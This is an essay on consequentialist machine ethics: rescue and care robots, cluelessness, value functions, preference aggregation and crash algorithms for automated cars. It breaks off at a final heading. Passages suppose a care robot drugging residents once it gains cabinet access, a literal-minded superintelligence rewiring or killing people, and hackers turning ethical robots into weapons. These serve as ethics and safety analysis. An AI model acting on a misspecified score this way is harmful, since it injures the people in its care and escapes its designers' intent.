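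Like Jeremy, the consequence engine can compare only the options on its list, and all of A's options were places to drive to. A person in A's position would probably shout "Stop!", which might have saved both H and H2 if they had been people. The list also had no two-stage plans, so A could not choose to head off H and then go for H2, although it happened to do that in three runs. Adding such plans would quickly exhaust the budget, since 30 first destinations, each with 30 possible second ones, make 900 options.

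Vanderelst and Winfield gave their robot at most five options: the two target locations in the arena and three points along the human's predicted path. They defend short lists by citing research in which people seemed to consider only two or three strategies at a time. But people can usually think of another strategy when those look bad, whereas the robot's list came from a fixed procedure. The robot also assumed that the human was walking to whichever location she was facing, and placed the three interception points on the way there. If she was looking over her shoulder, the robot might have left out the only point where it could have stopped her.

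In a setting as limited as an arena with one hazard, designers can anticipate the options that matter fairly well. In a home, they would at least need to include some all-purpose options, such as warning the person, asking a question or calling for help.

### Where prediction stops

The consequence engine predicts only ten seconds ahead, so it ignores any later differences between the options. As a result, A can fail to save H even in the arena. H covers 70 centimetres in ten seconds and A covers at most a metre. Suppose H is 1.4 metres from the hole, and A must travel 1.5 metres to cut it off. H will reach the hole in 20 seconds, so A has time to spare if it leaves at once. But the engine predicts no fall until H is 70 centimetres away. Unless A happens to have moved closer by then, it can no longer arrive in time. A longer horizon would fix this case, but it would take more computing time,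 and prediction errors grow with the horizon.

Most of those errors concern other agents. A's engine predicted that H would continue in a straight line at its current speed. Winfield and colleagues admit that H did not travel in a perfect line, but the engine made a new prediction every half second, so the errors shrank as A approached. Frequent updates work well for small errors about movement, but they don't help with acts that the robot cannot undo. One of Utilibot's emergency actions is to give the user an aspirin, which Cloos describes as non-threatening and recommends for strokes. However, some strokes are bleeds in the brain, which aspirin can make worse, so doctors normally do a scan first. A network with a single entry for "stroke" would predict a benefit in every case, and new readings could correct that prediction only after the patient had swallowed the aspirin.

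People also react to the robot. H turned away when A approached because its program made it avoid obstacles, but a real pedestrian might speed up to get past. Two rescue robots may both go to the same person and leave another to fall if each predicts that the other robot will carry on as before. Cloos left such problems for a third version of Utilibot, which would look after two people and use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose.

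Vanderelst and Winfield call the model of the human potentially the hardest part of such a system to build. They propose keeping the domain narrow, because the model only has to be as complex as the robot and its job require. They cite a shop robot that predicts when to approach a customer, and a nursing robot that estimates how comfortable a patient is while it lifts her out of bed. These examples support their case for the task itself, but an excellent model of comfort during lifting could still fail to predict that a patient who is always lifted may lose the strength to stand.

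### Effects that nobody can foresee

A consequentialist cares about all the effects of an act, including those centuries later. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that this makes consequentialism useless as a guide to action. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) lay out the premises. Many important acts, and indirectly a great many trivial ones, affect which people will exist. The effects of such acts spread without limit, and nobody can trace them. The foreseeable effects are a tiny share of the total, so we can learn almost nothing from them about which act has the best consequences overall.

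Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, illustrates the problem with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay almost certainly changes which child they conceive, and a different child will live a different life and have different descendants. The effects therefore do not fade over time, and no one can count on the actual good and bad effects to cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to add or subtract 1, the total will on average be about 80 away from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects.

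Greaves's reply is that such effects cancel in expectation. Suppose that helping might lead to a distant outcome worth v₁, and not helping to one worth v₂. The reverse is just as likely: helping leads to v₂ and not helping to v₁. If each possibility has probability p, their contribution to the difference in expected value is

p(v₁ − v₂) + p(v₂ − v₁) = 0

This holds however large v₁ and v₂ are. A machine that maximises expected value may therefore ignore the unforeseeable effects and compare only the foreseeable ones. On this view, the robot does not need to simulate the next thousand years to decide whether to help the old lady across the road.

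The reply relies on a principle of indifference, which says to give equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and in its general form it does lead to contradictions. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, the probability that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if you list every colour. Greaves answers that this refutes only the unrestricted principle, and that doctors and scientists rely on restricted versions when they interpret medical trials. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that nobody can prove the principle independently, but argues that giving it up would mean giving up all practical rationality, not just consequentialism.

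Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, points out that the probabilities are rarely exactly equal. For example, helping the old lady makes you more likely to befriend her or fall in love with her son. Small differences in probability can outweigh everything else when the stakes are large. If an act makes a disaster that kills ten million people more likely by one in a million, that adds ten expected deaths. Friederich therefore proposes a looser test, under which an agent may set the unforeseeable effects aside if there is no reason to think that those of one act would tend to be substantially better. This test is more realistic, but it no longer guarantees that these effects contribute exactly zero to the formula, and it relies on a judgement about what counts as a reason.

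Even the looser test fails when there are good reasons on both sides, a situation Greaves calls complex cluelessness. The main example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving a child's life also affects the size of the future population, and there are serious arguments that a larger population is good and serious arguments that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference does not justify treating them as cancelling out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) denies that the simple and complex cases can be separated, and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

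Complex cluelessness affects rescue robots too. A robot that stops a child from falling into a hole also adds a person to the future population, just as the bed net does. Hardly anyone would conclude that the robot should hesitate. But cancellation does not justify ignoring the effect on population, so the designers need another reason to leave it out.

One response is to represent the uncertainty with a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. Greaves shows that the advice then depends on which decision rule the machine uses. Suppose some estimates in the set favour one act and the rest favour the other. A permissive rule, which forbids an act only if every estimate ranks some alternative above it, allows both. A strict rule, which forbids an act if any estimate ranks an alternative above it, allows neither and leaves the machine with no permitted act. A machine with a single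 estimate avoids this problem, but it will produce an answer even when there is no good basis for one.

Other consequentialists question whether ignorance counts against the theory. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, argues that what matters is a separate question from whether we can reliably track it. Slater (2026), in The Journal of Ethics, suggests that consequentialists could accept widespread ignorance about which acts are right. These replies may save consequentialism as a criterion of rightness, but they don't provide the decision procedure a robot needs.

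Slater's other suggestion, that the argument does not affect "closed scenarios" (cases whose description rules out any spreading effects), looks more useful to engineers. Keeping a robot's domain narrow is the engineering equivalent. Winfield's arena came close to a closed scenario, because H had no later life that a rescue could affect. In a care home, designers can restrict what a robot's model contains, but the people it rescues will still go on to affect others, for example by having children or voting.

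Repeated use also makes some side effects systematic. If thousands of care robots reliably phone a patient's daughter in an emergency, daughters may visit less because they feel less needed, or visit more happily because they no longer come just to check. No single robot could discover which effect is larger by simulating one bedroom, but people could find out by comparing homes with and without the robots. *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences even when nobody can trace the effects of a single act. Such patterns are easier to study in thousands of robots running the same program than in individual humans, at least for effects that appear within a few years.

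### Why Winfield turned against ethical robots

In the 2025 talk, Winfield said that no ethical robots were in real-world use, that there would probably be none for some years, and, in the title, that we probably should not make them. Winfield had explained why in a 2018 Robohub article, *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, written after an experiment with Vanderelst. In that experiment, a very small change to the program turned a helpful robot into an aggressive one, since a robot that can predict how to keep someone safe can use the same predictions to harm them.

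Winfield described three dangers. An unscrupulous manufacturer might build in behaviour that exploits vulnerable users. If owners or technicians can adjust a robot's ethical settings, they might choose bad ones, by mistake or on purpose. Most seriously, hackers might alter the ethics of a whole fleet of driverless cars and turn them into weapons. Fixed settings would prevent owners and technicians from making adjustments, and encryption would make hacking harder, but Winfield doubted that either would stop a determined attacker. Two years earlier, Winfield had thought that the benefits outweighed the risks.

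The argument is strongest against designs like the consequence engine, where a few lines of code determine whom the robot protects. It is weaker as a case against prediction, because a driverless car with no explicit ethics must still predict where pedestrians will walk to avoid them. Winfield accepts that hackers can attack such cars too, but thinks the cars would be much harder to turn into weapons. If that is right, manufacturers have a reason to leave out the explicit ethical rule, even though a car without one would never move into danger to save somebody.

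## Putting a value on each outcome

The designers of the robots in the last section had to decide what to measure before the robots could compare outcomes. Winfield's team scored physical danger. Cloos's scale ran from death to ideal vital signs, so loneliness would not lower a person's score. That is reasonable for a health monitor, but a machine that weighs outcomes in general needs a fuller value function. To write one, the designer must take a position on questions that divide moral philosophers.

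Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, call these questions the "free variables" of consequentialism. Researchers had suggested consequentialism as an organising principle for artificial moral agents while admitting that it comes in many versions. *Which consequentialism?* argues that this variety is a problem, because intuitions conflict about how to set each variable and a program cannot run until all of them are set.

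### Pleasure, preferences or a list of goods

Jeremy's five-point scale measured pleasure. According to the summary of the paper on the online forum LessWrong, utilitarians who agree that only pleasure and pain matter still disagree about how much each experience is worth. For example, they don't agree on how many evenings of music make up for a night of toothache.

Preference utilitarians value the satisfaction of preferences instead. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* gives the usual definition, on which a preference is satisfied if and only if what the person prefers is the case. She need not find out or feel anything.

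Suppose a woman in a care home asks the robot how her old dog is getting on with its new owner, and the dog has died. A robot that values only pleasure should say that the dog is fine, provided she will never learn otherwise. On the preference view, the lie does not fulfil her wish that the dog be well, and if she also wants the truth, it frustrates that wish. If she would rather not know, the preference view may favour the lie too. A designer who counts knowledge as a good alongside pleasure can still treat her ignorance as a reason against the lie.

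Preference utilitarians must also decide which preferences to count. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) distinguishes preferences that adapt to circumstances, preferences a person would have if well informed, and personal preferences that may be irrational or selfish. A resident who stopped wanting visitors after years without any has adapted to solitude, and she might change her mind if she knew how much she would enjoy company.

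A list of several goods is hard to turn into the single number that the expected-value formula needs for each outcome. Somebody has to decide, for example, how much pleasure a given amount of knowledge is worth, and the formula can't be used if there is no such exchange rate. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) describes a planning agent with several values that do not reduce to one another, so the single number is hard to produce for this agent too.

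### Whose welfare, and how many people

The designer must also decide whose pleasures or preferences go into the sum. People slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, which Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes as a likely moral catastrophe if chickens feel pain and fear. Even if a chicken's suffering counts for only a thousandth of a human's, the slaughter is equivalent to the same suffering in 200,000 people a day. A robot that plans a care home's menus will choose differently depending on whether the designer sets this weight at a thousandth, a millionth or zero.

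The essay on Reducing Suffering that recommends preference utilitarianism for machines argues against any sharp cut-off for which creatures count. If only those above some level of intelligence count, two nearly identical creatures on either side of the line get completely different treatment. A sliding scale avoids this, but it requires a numerical weight for every species.

The value of an outcome also depends on how a machine counts people who do not exist yet. Suppose a policy would add 50 people, each with a welfare of 5, to a community of 100 people who have 8 each, and would lower the welfare of each original member by 0.1. Total welfare would rise from 800 to 1,040, while the average would fall from 8 to about 6.9. A machine that maximises the total would adopt the policy, and one that maximises the average would reject it. If the newcomers had 9 each, the average would rise to about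 8.3, and both machines would adopt it. A machine that counts only existing people would reject the policy in either case, because their total welfare would fall from 800 to 790.

Forethought estimates that if American women had continued to have at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people. A total utilitarian could regard the missing people as an enormous loss of well-being. That thought would not occur to most people who call themselves consequentialists.

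Recent designs still leave these variables open. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) contains a constitution that directs a consequentialist AI to bring about the best outcomes "given a specified theory of value and scope of moral concern". The constitution accepts both pleasure and satisfied preferences as valuable, both totals and averages as ways of adding up welfare, and both broader and narrower moral communities. A language model trained on it presumably has to fill the gaps with whatever it learned elsewhere.

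### Why theories that agree today may come apart

In everyday cases, the choice of a theory of value hardly seems to matter. The care robot should fetch a nurse when someone falls, whichever theory it follows. Total and average welfare rank outcomes the same way when the number of people is fixed, because the average is the total divided by that number. Agreement in these cases does not show that machines built on different versions of consequentialism would behave much alike in others.

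Shulman and colleagues think this is a mistake, because the agreement comes from the human philosophers and not from their theories. According to LessWrong's summary, they rely on research suggesting that moral decisions arise from unconscious intuitions and that the reasons people give are mostly rationalisations. A hedonist and a preference utilitarian agree so often because they share these intuitions. A machine with only the explicit theory would lack every intuition that its designers forgot to write down, and would follow the theory to conclusions that its human supporters never reach.

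The argument requires only that a philosopher who derives a monstrous conclusion usually rechecks the derivation instead of acting on the conclusion, which is a weaker claim than the one about rationalisation.

Forethought reaches a similar conclusion without relying on psychology. Hedonists and preference utilitarians agree that good health is valuable because it helps people both feel pleasure and get what they want. As technology improves, people will run out of such shared means and start optimising for the ends themselves. A life optimised for pleasure might be undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which a preference utilitarian would not consider an improvement. This argument matters little for a care robot, which cannot change anyone's life that thoroughly.

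A companion paper, *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009), explains why such differences are dangerous in a powerful machine. Work on moral machines normally assumes that humans are stronger than the machine, can test it in realistic conditions, and can supervise its gradual improvement. These assumptions may all fail for a machine far more capable than people. The paper concludes that such a machine would need an explicit utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) and values that fully reflect humanity's.

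This seems to conflict with *Which consequentialism?*, which rejects writing a moral theory into a machine from the top down. The two papers are compatible if that objection is about where the values come from. Shulman and colleagues doubt that philosophical debate alone will produce a consensus, and they worry that a machine learning from examples will generalise wrongly. They propose using moral psychology, neuroscience and experimental philosophy to help generate better theories. Research in these fields can show what people value, but a survey of attitudes to chickens would not settle how much a chicken ought to count.

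### Inferring preferences from physical behaviour

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to set most of the variables with a single mathematical definition. Formal versions of utilitarianism usually start with a list of agents and a utility function for each, as Gips's weighted sum does, but the physical world has no such list. Oesterheld therefore wants a definition that can be applied to matter itself and that determines which parts of it have preferences and what those preferences are.

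The setting is a cellular automaton, a simplified world made of cells. Each cell is in one of a few states, and a fixed rule turns the current pattern into the next one. A "structure" is any pattern on a finite set of cells, whether it looks like a creature, half a creature or nothing in particular. A utility function u gives a number to each possible history of the whole world. To find out how far a structure s has u as its goal, Oesterheld treats u as a hypothesis that would explain why s is there, and applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence:

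P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would put s there. It is high if s serves u unusually well. P(u) is the plausibility of the goal before anyone looks at s, and it is lower for complicated goals. P(s) is the probability of s across all possible goals, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 1.

Take a thermostat, and pretend that only two utility functions are possible. One is higher the closer the room stays to 20 degrees, and the other is constant, so that nothing matters to it. Give them prior probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose an agent who wanted a room at 20 degrees would choose this arrangement of parts one time in a hundred, and an agent who wanted nothing would hit on it one time in ten thousand. The probability that the thermostat's goal is a steady temperature is then

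(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.0001 × 0.9) ≈ 0.92

A heap of gravel serves no goal better than countless other heaps would, so nearly all its probability goes to constant utility functions, which never affect a choice because they give every outcome the same value.

The welfare of a structure s in a history h is the sum of P(u | s) × u(h) over all utility functions u. The value of the history is the sum of the welfare of every structure that ever exists. So the formula counts animals, includes future people on the same terms as present ones, and maximises total welfare.

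Nobody can compute the formula. A grid of only 10 by 10 cells contains 2¹⁰⁰ sets of cells, more than a million trillion trillion, and the formula includes every one of them at every moment. For each set, it also includes all possible utility functions, of which there are infinitely many. Oesterheld suggests measuring a goal's complexity with Solomonoff's prior, which no program can calculate exactly. The infinite sum may not converge, or its value may depend on the order in which the terms are added. Applying the formula to the real world would also require complete information about every particle.

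Oesterheld accepts all this and offers the formula as a specification to learn from. But nobody can run it to check whether it gives sensible answers. Oesterheld mentions that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. Overlap looks like another problem. A woman and the same woman minus one fingernail are different structures with almost the same goals, so the formula appears to count her an astronomical number of times, and to count a larger body more often than a smaller one.

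Others question the idea behind the formula. niplav (2023), who is unconvinced by preference utilitarianism, asks which kinds of physical structure have preferences and where those preferences are located. One can answer with probabilities, using Bayes' theorem, but a hedonist will say that a thermostat has no welfare whatever the probability, because it feels nothing. Carl Shulman disagrees with the hedonist in an interview discussed in *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI*, following philosophers who think that preferences, desires and goals can give a being moral status even without consciousness.

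### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Oesterheld does not specify how to scale each utility function. The functions u and 2u describe the same preferences, but 2u counts twice as much in a sum. We cannot tell which to use from an agent's behaviour, because maximising u and maximising 2u lead to the same choices.

Much depends on how a robot scales people's ratings before adding them. For example, a robot has two residents' ratings of three options, x, y and z, and must choose one option for both residents, Ann and Bo. It can add the ratings as they are or first rescale each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1.

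| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's rating | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Bo's rating | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| **Raw total** | **10** | 4 | 9 |
| Ann, rescaled | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bo, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| **Rescaled total** | 1 | 1 | **1.35** |

Option x has the highest raw total, and z has the highest rescaled total. If the robot multiplies Bo's ratings by a weight w, it chooses x when w is below 4/3, z when w is between 4/3 and 6, and y when w is above 6. Rescaling is equivalent to a weight of 2.5. The robot can therefore choose any of the three options depending on the weight, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

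The right weight depends on facts that are not in the table. If x would relieve Ann's severe pain and Bo merely prefers one radio station to another, rescaling exaggerates Bo's interest. But if Bo cares just as much as Ann and rarely uses high numbers, the raw total undercounts his interest.

Economists have long studied how to combine individual preferences into a social ranking, and *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) summarises the main results. Kenneth Arrow proved that a rule using only each person's ranking of three or more options, with no comparisons between people, cannot meet three modest conditions together: it must follow any unanimous preference, rank two options without regard to the others, and not simply obey one person. Amartya Sen showed that rules can meet these conditions if some comparisons between people are allowed. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and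 society all maximise expected utility, and society respects unanimity, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. This is the best-known argument for adding utilities, but *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that Harsanyi does not identify the weights. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) finds that a single set of preferences can be compatible with several comparable scales, each with its own unit.

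Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities to the same range and then adds them up. Its appeal is that no one gains influence by using bigger numbers. Its drawback is that the result can depend on which options are on the list. If we add a fourth option that Ann rates 0 and Bo rates −6, which neither would choose, Bo's ratings span 10 points instead of 4. His rescaled scores become 0.6 for x, 1 for y and 0.9 for z. The totals are then 1.6, 1 and 1.5, and the robot switches from z to x because of an option it will never take. Designers can prevent this by fixing each person's scale in advance, over everything that might happen to them, but they then have to decide what the worst and best possibilities are.

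Engineers who combine people's preferences today assume a common scale. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), which analyses how well training on human comparisons serves users on average, assumes that every user's utility lies between 0 and 1. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages the weights that different stakeholders give to the features of a policy, after scaling each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1. It mentions that one could make the weights themselves add up to 1 instead. The first method gives more influence to people with mixed priorities. Someone who cares about two features in the ratio 3 to 4 gets weights of 0.6 and 0.8 by the first method but only 0.43 and 0.57 by the second, while someone who cares about a single feature gets a weight of 1 either way.

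A machine that can't compare how much an outcome matters to different people would reject some changes that most people want. It could approve only changes that harm nobody, or whose winners could compensate the losers. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* gives the case of a billionaire who passes a homeless girl in the cold. Buying her a coat would cost him money and she could never pay him back, so a machine using either test would reject the purchase. Most people would still want him to buy the coat, because they judge that it matters more to her than the money does to him.

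### Whether moral goods can have numbers

A more basic objection is that moral goods are not quantities at all. Anderson and Anderson list this first among the philosophical concerns about their field, where they ask whether ethics is the sort of thing that can be computed. The earlier reply based on pain scales shows only that people can rank their pains.

Health economists value outcomes in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which Britain's National Health Service uses to judge whether treatments are worth their cost. A year in full health counts as 1 and death as 0. To place a condition between them, researchers may ask people how many healthy years they would consider as good as ten years with the condition. If the answer is seven, a year with the condition counts as 0.7. Differences on this scale are meaningful, and outcomes for different people can be compared because a healthy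 year counts the same for everyone.

QALYs would have helped with the missed stroke drug. Suppose a stroke would lower a woman's quality of life by 0.3 for five years, a loss of 1.5 QALYs. A disturbed night might lower it by 0.1 for one day, a loss of about 0.00027. The stroke is then over five thousand times as bad, a difference far beyond the range of Jeremy's scale. The robot should wake her and her husband if the risk of a stroke is greater than about one in 2,700. These figures are open to dispute, but their ratio would have to be too high by a factor of about 27 before a one-in-a-hundred risk justified letting her sleep.

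The method works because people are willing to trade length of life against health, and it is less convincing where they refuse to trade. For the man who declines an antibiotic on religious grounds, QALYs measure the years he will lose but not his right to decide. Researchers could ask how many healthy years he would give up to keep that right, but he might reasonably refuse to treat it as something to trade. A consequentialist can reply that any machine that overrides people only some of the time is assigning a value to autonomy anyway, though this is true only if its choices are consistent enough to imply a single value.

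### What a strong optimiser does with a wrong value function

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argue that a roughly correct value function could be disastrous in a powerful enough machine. They imagine a "Golem Genie" that will enforce throughout the universe whatever moral theory you give it. It takes every instruction literally, like the golem in some stories from Jewish folklore, and it can reach its goals by methods no human would expect.

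A machine told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant possible experience for ever. A more scientific definition of pleasure does not obviously help. Some neuroscientists think that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, so a machine could rewire people to feel the maximum gloss while lying motionless on the ground. A machine told to minimise human suffering could painlessly kill everyone. Satisfying people's desires is also a problematic goal, because those desires conflict, and because it would be easier for a machine to make everyone want to lie on the ground than to build a world that satisfies the desires they already have.

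Suppose a care robot scores options by how happy residents say they are. Better meals score 2 and more visits score 3, and both scores are accurate. Keeping everyone on a euphoric drug scores 10, though its true value is −8. If the robot can only arrange meals and visits, it will choose visits, and its designers will see nothing wrong. If they later give it access to the medicine cabinet, it will choose the drug. The value function was always wrong, but testing could not reveal the mistake before the robot had access to the drug.

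Even a strong optimiser won't reveal every scoring error. If the robot scored better meals at 2.5 instead of 2, its choice would stay the same. An error matters when it lifts a bad option above all the good ones, and a machine with more options is more likely to find one like this. A designer therefore has more reason to worry about extreme outcomes than about small inaccuracies in scoring ordinary ones.

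Muehlhauser and Helm's argument also assumes that the machine interprets instructions literally. Modern language models do this much less, and one asked to keep residents happy will normally infer that this does not mean drugging them. This weakens the argument as a prediction about machines that take instructions in ordinary language. The problem remains for a machine that correctly infers what people meant but selects its actions by a numerical score that someone got wrong.

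The essay on Reducing Suffering, which Oesterheld originally wrote as part of the 2015 paper, defends preference utilitarianism against critics who describe a horrible result and add that nobody wants it. It replies that a machine that satisfies preferences will not bring about such a result, precisely because nobody wants it. This is a good answer if the machine has to respect the preferences people have now. Oesterheld's own formula, however, counts everyone who ever exists. The sum would include present people's objections to rewiring, but also the satisfaction of all the contented people lying on the ground afterwards, and there might be far more of them.

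A hedonist can accept the universe of tiny blissful minds. Muehlhauser and Helm take our dislike of such worlds as evidence that we value more than pleasure. But they also cite experiments in which the smell of fresh bread affected people's moral judgements, and others in which men explained why they had preferred a photograph of a face that they had in fact rejected. If people know their own values so poorly, their dislike of a universe of tiny minds is weak evidence about what is good. It better supports the more modest claim that nobody can yet write those values down.

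Muehlhauser and Helm keep consequentialism and recommend that a machine satisfy the preferences people would have if they knew more and had reflected longer, an approach they call value extrapolation. Reflection might remove contradictions from people's desires and make them simpler to specify, and it would leave room for moral progress after the machine is running. The open problems they list include which method of extrapolation to use, whether different people's values would converge, and whose values to extrapolate. The last problem again leaves designers with a choice. If they extrapolate only the values of living humans, how much chickens and future people count will depend entirely on what those humans would want on reflection.

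## Adding up benefits and harms across people

Once a machine has a number for how each person would fare under each option, it has to combine the numbers to rank the options. Utilitarians add them up. Automated driving is a good place to study this step because almost everything a car does in traffic makes some people safer and others less safe. For example, a car that pulls out to give a cyclist more room also moves closer to the oncoming lane.

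Engineers often define a road user's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to that person, with harm measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A risk of 0.09 can therefore mean a 10% chance of a harm of 0.9, or an 18% chance of a harm of 0.5. Suppose a car must choose between two manoeuvres near three people. Manoeuvre 1 gives one of them a risk of 0.09 and the others no risk. Manoeuvre 2 gives each of them a risk of 0.04. Real manoeuvres are far safer, but dividing every risk by a thousand would not change any of the choices below.

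| Rule | What it minimises | Manoeuvre 1 | Manoeuvre 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Total risk | 0.09 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Maximin | The highest individual risk | 0.09 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Equality | The average gap between two people | 0.06 | 0 | 2 |
| Extra weight for the worse off | The total of the squared risks | 0.0081 | 0.0048 | 2 |

The sum rule picks manoeuvre 1 because it does the least expected harm overall. The rule ignores who bears the harm. If manoeuvre 2 gave each person a risk of 0.03, it would rank the two manoeuvres equally. Card and Smith list this disregard for who is harmed among the main difficulties of utilitarianism, and add that most remedies seem to undermine the theory's simplicity.

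Under maximin, an agent makes the worst-off person as well off as possible and considers everyone else only to break ties. Equality is hard to accept as the only rule, because it favors a 0.5 risk of harm for each of three people over a 0.01 risk for one of them and none for the others. Designers who care about equality therefore combine it with another rule.

The last rule counts everybody but gives more weight to those who face more risk. It squares each risk before adding, but a designer could use a different power. A power of 1 gives the sum rule, and very high powers give nearly the same choices as maximin. In this example the choice switches to manoeuvre 2 at a power of about 1.35, so someone who thinks the sum rule is unfair here needs to depart from it only modestly.

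### A Rawlsian algorithm for crashes

The best-known proposal to use maximin in cars comes from the philosopher Derek Leben. It draws on John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position in it. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) applies this idea to crashes in which every available action harms somebody. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, then picks the action that a self-interested person would agree to from a fair bargaining position. Leben follows Rawls in assuming that such a person would use maximin, so the car chooses the action with the highest minimum probability of survival.

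Keeling (2018) argues in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that we have reason to reject this answer. An example with invented numbers shows one difficulty. A car carrying one passenger is heading for five pedestrians, and it can either swerve into a wall or brake in its lane.

| Action | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
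|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2.46 |

Maximin requires the car to brake. Braking raises the lowest chance of survival by one percentage point but increases expected deaths by almost two. The choice would be the same with fifty pedestrians instead of five.

A self-interested person also seems unlikely to agree to this. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people would have a survival probability of about 0.91 if the car swerved and 0.59 if it braked. The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning in the 1950s to argue that a fair bargaining position leads to utilitarianism. Rawls replied that people choosing the basic institutions of their society have no grounds for assigning such probabilities, and should not gamble with their whole lives. His reply is weaker for traffic, where statisticians can estimate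 how often people travel in cars, on bicycles and on foot.

In a later book, *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) defends maximin without relying on intuitions about cases. Leben thinks that morality developed because self-interested organisms needed to cooperate, and that moral theories can be better or worse at solving this problem. Leben argues that maximin solves it most effectively, while its rivals often fail to produce cooperation. If this is right, the fact that braking seems wrong is not decisive. But the example also raises a problem for maximin by Leben's own standard, since five of the six people would do better under a different rule and have little reason to cooperate under maximin.

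### A planner that mixes the rules

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022; journal version 2023), Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp combine several of these rules in software for both everyday driving and emergencies. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths for the car and estimates the risk of each path to every road user. It rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk. For example, it will stay behind a cyclist if overtaking is too dangerous. It then gives each remaining path penalties for risk, discomfort and slow progress, and chooses the path with the lowest total. If every path exceeds the maximum risk, it chooses among them on risk alone.

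A neural network predicts where the other road users will go, and from this the planner calculates the probability of a collision. To estimate the harm, it first works out how abruptly the crash would change each party's speed. For road user A, hit by B, the change is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. If a car of 1,500 kilograms at 10 metres per second hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle and is crossing its path at 5 metres per second, the cyclist's speed changes by about 10.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. A formula fitted to American crash records turns this change, together with the area of impact, into a probability of serious injury, which serves as the harm score. There is one version for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

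The team deliberately left out age, gender and property damage. They also declined to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. However, the planner's score is based on the probability of serious injury, so in effect it counts a death as no worse than a lifelong disabling injury, or even a badly broken thigh.

The risk cost has three main parts. The table applies them to the two manoeuvres, assuming that manoeuvre 1 carries a 10% chance of a harm of 0.9, and manoeuvre 2 a 5% chance of a harm of 0.8 to each person.

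| Part of the cost | What it measures | Manoeuvre 1 | Manoeuvre 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes principle | Average risk | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Equality principle | Average gap between two people's risks | 0.06 | 0 |
| Maximin principle | Greatest possible harm to anyone | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The planner multiplies each part by a weight and adds the results. If it used only the first two parts, it would choose manoeuvre 1 if average risk had more than six times the weight of equality, and manoeuvre 2 if average risk had less than that.

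The maximin part differs from Leben's rule because it ignores probability. Geisslinger and colleagues included it because a likely bruise and an unlikely death can have the same risk score, and they wanted the planner to treat the two differently. That aim is reasonable, but the formula can overcorrect. For example, a car might have two ways past a cyclist, with two other people nearby who are in no danger. The first brings a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 0.9, and the second an even chance of a harm of 0.5. With equal weights, the first path's total is about 0.9 and the second's is 0.75, so the planner chooses the second because its total is lower. The team raises the maximin part to a power of at least 1 to shrink it, but reversing this choice would take a power above 13. The limit on acceptable risk should exclude the second path beforehand, so the outcome depends heavily on where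 someone sets that limit.

The planner also gives less weight to people who are responsible for the danger. If a pedestrian runs into the road and the planner assigns her a responsibility of 0.5, it counts only half her risk in the average. Responsibility is always below 1, so nobody's risk is ignored completely. Motorised road users carry a little responsibility however well they drive, because their vehicles endanger others. One purpose of the weighting is to discourage people from stepping in front of automated cars, knowing the cars will stop. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing an attacker. The planner also ignores age, so it could not make allowances for a six-year-old chasing a ball.

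### What the driving simulations found

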